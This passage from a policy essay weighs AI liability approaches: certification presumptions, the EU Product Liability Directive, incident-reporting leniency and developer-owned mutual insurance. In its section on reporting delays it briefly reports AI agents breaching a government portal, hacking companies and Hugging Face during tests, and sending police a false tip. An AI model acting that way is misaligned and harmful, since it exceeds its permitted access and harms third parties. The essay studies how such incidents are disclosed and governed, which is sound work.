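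The patient already has to prove carelessness in an ordinary negligence case, so the presumption would disadvantage her less than it seems to. It would matter mainly when the evidence was weak or borderline. A jury told that state-approved experts had passed the model would probably want specific evidence to the contrary, such as proof that the developer had ignored a test on patients with weak kidneys. The presumption also wouldn't block a claim over defective design, as long as the court treated the model as a product.

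The public would learn little from certification. The certifier might see the developer's test results, but a doctor using the model would learn only that it had passed, and a model that passed overall could still perform badly for her patient.

The bigger doubt is about the certifiers, which supporters often call independent verification organisations. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that certifiers would lose no money if they were wrong. A certifier paid by developers would also have the same conflict of interest as the auditors in Illinois.

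Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat support this worry. Industrial plants there used to choose and pay their own auditors, and many auditors reported false readings just under the legal limit. In an experiment, the economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. Auditors became about 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants cut their pollution. A legislature that wanted to offer developers a presumption could have the state assign the certifier.

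SB 813 stalled in the state Senate's Appropriations Committee in 2025. Later that year California enacted SB 53, which requires disclosure from large developers and offers them no protection from lawsuits in return.

### Evidence that a court can order

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) compels disclosure after an injury. It covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The directive counts software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they took care.

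Suppose the patient lives in France and her hospital uses a model released in January 2027. She needs enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as her prescription, her blood tests and a record of the model's answer. The court can then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and can take steps to protect trade secrets. If the developer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the model was defective.

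The developer can rebut that presumption, but it will struggle to do so without disclosing its files. The patient must still show that the defect caused her bleed, though a court can presume this too if the injury is typical of the defect. The court can relax her burden further if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that her claim is likely true.

The PSLRA, which stays discovery, works in nearly the opposite order. American patients can already demand documents once a judge lets their case proceed, and judges can penalise a company that withholds them. The directive would change more in the many European countries where plaintiffs have had little power to demand the defendant's files.

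A court can't order a developer to disclose a test that it never ran, so negligence law can give developers a reason not to test. That reason is weaker under the directive, because a developer is liable for the overdoses even if it didn't know about them. The directive has a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, but a developer couldn't use it just because it had failed to look.

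Developers will probably argue that a wrong dose is information, not a product defect. In 2021 the EU's highest court considered an Austrian newspaper column that mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on sore skin for hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice was hurt, but the court held that bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The patient can reply with good reason that people buy a dosing model for its answers, so a model that gives dangerous ones doesn't work properly. No court has decided the point under the new directive.

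The directive also doesn't cover purely financial losses, so a client harmed by a model's bad legal advice would usually have to rely on other law. Models already on the market stay under the old rules from 1985, unless a later update changes them enough that the law treats them as new. If a country misses the December deadline, patients there can't sue a private company on the directive alone, but their courts would have to interpret existing national law to match the directive as far as they could.

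### Leniency for reporting incidents

An incident report can be more useful for preventing the next incident than a model card, which describes a model before anything has gone wrong, but it can also be more dangerous to the company that writes it. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that a candid report may set out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. A plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor would want that information.

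Developers have often been slow to report. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, waited a month to tell the government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that Gemini had hacked three companies during a test by an outside lab, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked.

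State laws set much shorter deadlines. California gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. From January 2027, New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours. But the three laws define such incidents narrowly, and Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition. California officials said even the attack on Hugging Face fell below their threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI.

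In October 2026, the White House's AI task force told developers that they must disclose and remedy incidents involving their models, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The task force named no penalty for companies that failed to do so, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026).

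On November 12, task force officials recommended that federal agencies ease liability to encourage disclosure, according to Eastland's *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (2026). The details come from one anonymous official. 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026) reports that the task force asked agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months or longer, because the usual thresholds for acting on cybersecurity incidents might be outdated and discourage companies from sharing information.

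The administration's public statement about the same meeting was narrower. It referred to helping providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, come forward without fear of legal consequences, according to *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune. For AI developers, it mentioned only progress on national reporting standards. Both accounts can be true, but developers have no written promise of leniency to rely on. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told AI companies in September that "we cannot absolve you of responsibility".

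Nothing in these reports suggests that the task force wants to limit private lawsuits. If it doesn't, its plan is the reverse of the securities safe harbour, which limits only private suits. The patient would keep all her claims, but she might lose the help of a regulator's investigation.

Another federal law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, already protects companies from liability for specified kinds of monitoring and for sharing details of cyber threats and defences. It does not excuse a company for having weak security. The law is due to lapse on December 11, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

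Aviation has the longest experience with leniency. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Another airline's crew had nearly made the same mistake about six weeks earlier, but that airline had warned only its own pilots. The FAA soon set up a reporting programme, but pilots hesitated to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began to collect the reports instead.

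NASA removes identifying details before sharing what it learns from the reports. The FAA doesn't use the reports for enforcement, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. A pilot who accidentally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, though the FAA can still record the violation. The programme has received more than two million reports, so people are willing to report their mistakes under these terms, though we can't tell from that total how many crashes the reports prevented.

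The pilots' bargain takes very little away from injured people, since it excludes accidents and doesn't limit private suits. It is harder to copy for AI because there are only a few frontier developers. Even with the company's name removed, readers would know which developer had filed a report about an agent that attacked Hugging Face. Individual engineers might be a better match for pilots, since an engineer could report a skipped test to a neutral body without her employer's approval.

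Leniency also can't speed up the discovery of an incident. During a test in July 2026, one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October, according to Hoefer. Nearly all the delay came before Anthropic knew it had anything to report. By contrast, a promise of leniency might shorten a delay like OpenAI's month of silence after the Australian breach.

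GovAI therefore treats leniency as one part of a larger system. It recommends trying out safe harbours for candid early reports and requiring developers to report near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. Developers would also have to preserve specified data, plan how to fix each failure and accept independent investigations of serious cases. The plans and investigations would prevent a developer from reporting a fault to gain leniency and then leaving it in place.

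Legislators could reward reporting with some protection from private suits, as American antitrust law does. The first company to confess to taking part in a price-fixing cartel can escape prosecution, and if it also helps the cartel's victims with their lawsuits, it pays them their actual losses instead of triple damages. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer that promptly reported the overdoses and gave patients its records might be safe from punitive damages. A patient could no longer seek those damages, but she would have the evidence she needs to recover the cost of her injury.

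### An insurer that developers own

Insurers pay when something goes wrong, so they already study how their customers behave. Nearly every American state requires car owners to carry liability insurance, and the insurers fund an institute that rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians. AI Frontiers argues that compulsory insurance for AI developers would give insurers a similar financial reason to judge those developers accurately.

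Ordinary insurers may not want to cover AI risks. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) reports that some have begun to exclude these risks from their policies, while specialist insurers and start-ups try to provide the missing cover. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes that frontier developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. The mutual would enforce safety standards, have members review each other's incidents and pool safety research. Trout has also argued for a mutual, and is a research fellow at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in this market.

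Developers would pay premiums to a mutual insurer and let it inspect their work, and in return it would pay claims against them. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a related regime, in which developers would share liability for harm that one of them could not pay for alone. This would give victims more money and give each company a reason to watch its rivals.

In Ramakrishnan's example, a strictly liable developer with $5 billion in assets took only the basic safety measures. If a mutual had $20 billion at stake, the advanced measures would save it $100 million in expected payments for an extra $40 million, so it would insist on them. It would insist on the comprehensive measures only if it had more than $37.5 billion at stake, which is less than a fifth of the possible harm.

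Mutual insurers have worked in other fields. Trout, Dattani and Kvist's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* cites the Philadelphia Contributionship, a fire insurer founded by Benjamin Franklin in 1752, which encouraged building in brick and spread fire-prevention practices. In a medical example closer to the dosing case, the insurer owned by Harvard's teaching hospitals found in the 1980s that anaesthetists accounted for a share of its payouts far out of proportion to their numbers. Harvard's anaesthetists then adopted minimum standards for monitoring patients, and serious accidents became rarer, although better monitoring equipment was also spreading at the time.

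Both insurers had many similar losses to learn from. A frontier mutual would have perhaps half a dozen members and possibly no disasters to learn from. It could learn more from near misses, which is another reason to make developers report them. One failure could also affect several members if they used similar training methods, and the mutual would then face its largest claims when its members could least afford to contribute.

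A mutual might also fail to produce public disclosure. Its inspectors could learn that nobody had checked the ten thousand dosing answers, but publishing this would invite claims that the mutual would have to pay. It would have as much reason to keep quiet about the original lie as to make the developer run the check. A law requiring developers to insure would therefore also need to require the insurer to report false public statements to a regulator.

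In *Reinsuring AI*, Stetler (2025) proposes three layers of coverage for losses beyond the industry's means: compulsory private insurance, a shared industry pool, and federal reinsurance (insurance for insurers). Victims of a very large disaster would be much more likely to be paid, but taxpayers would bear the risk that the government had charged too little for the reinsurance.

Liability insurance pays only what its customer owes, so none of these layers would pay claims that a statute like SB 3444 had cancelled.
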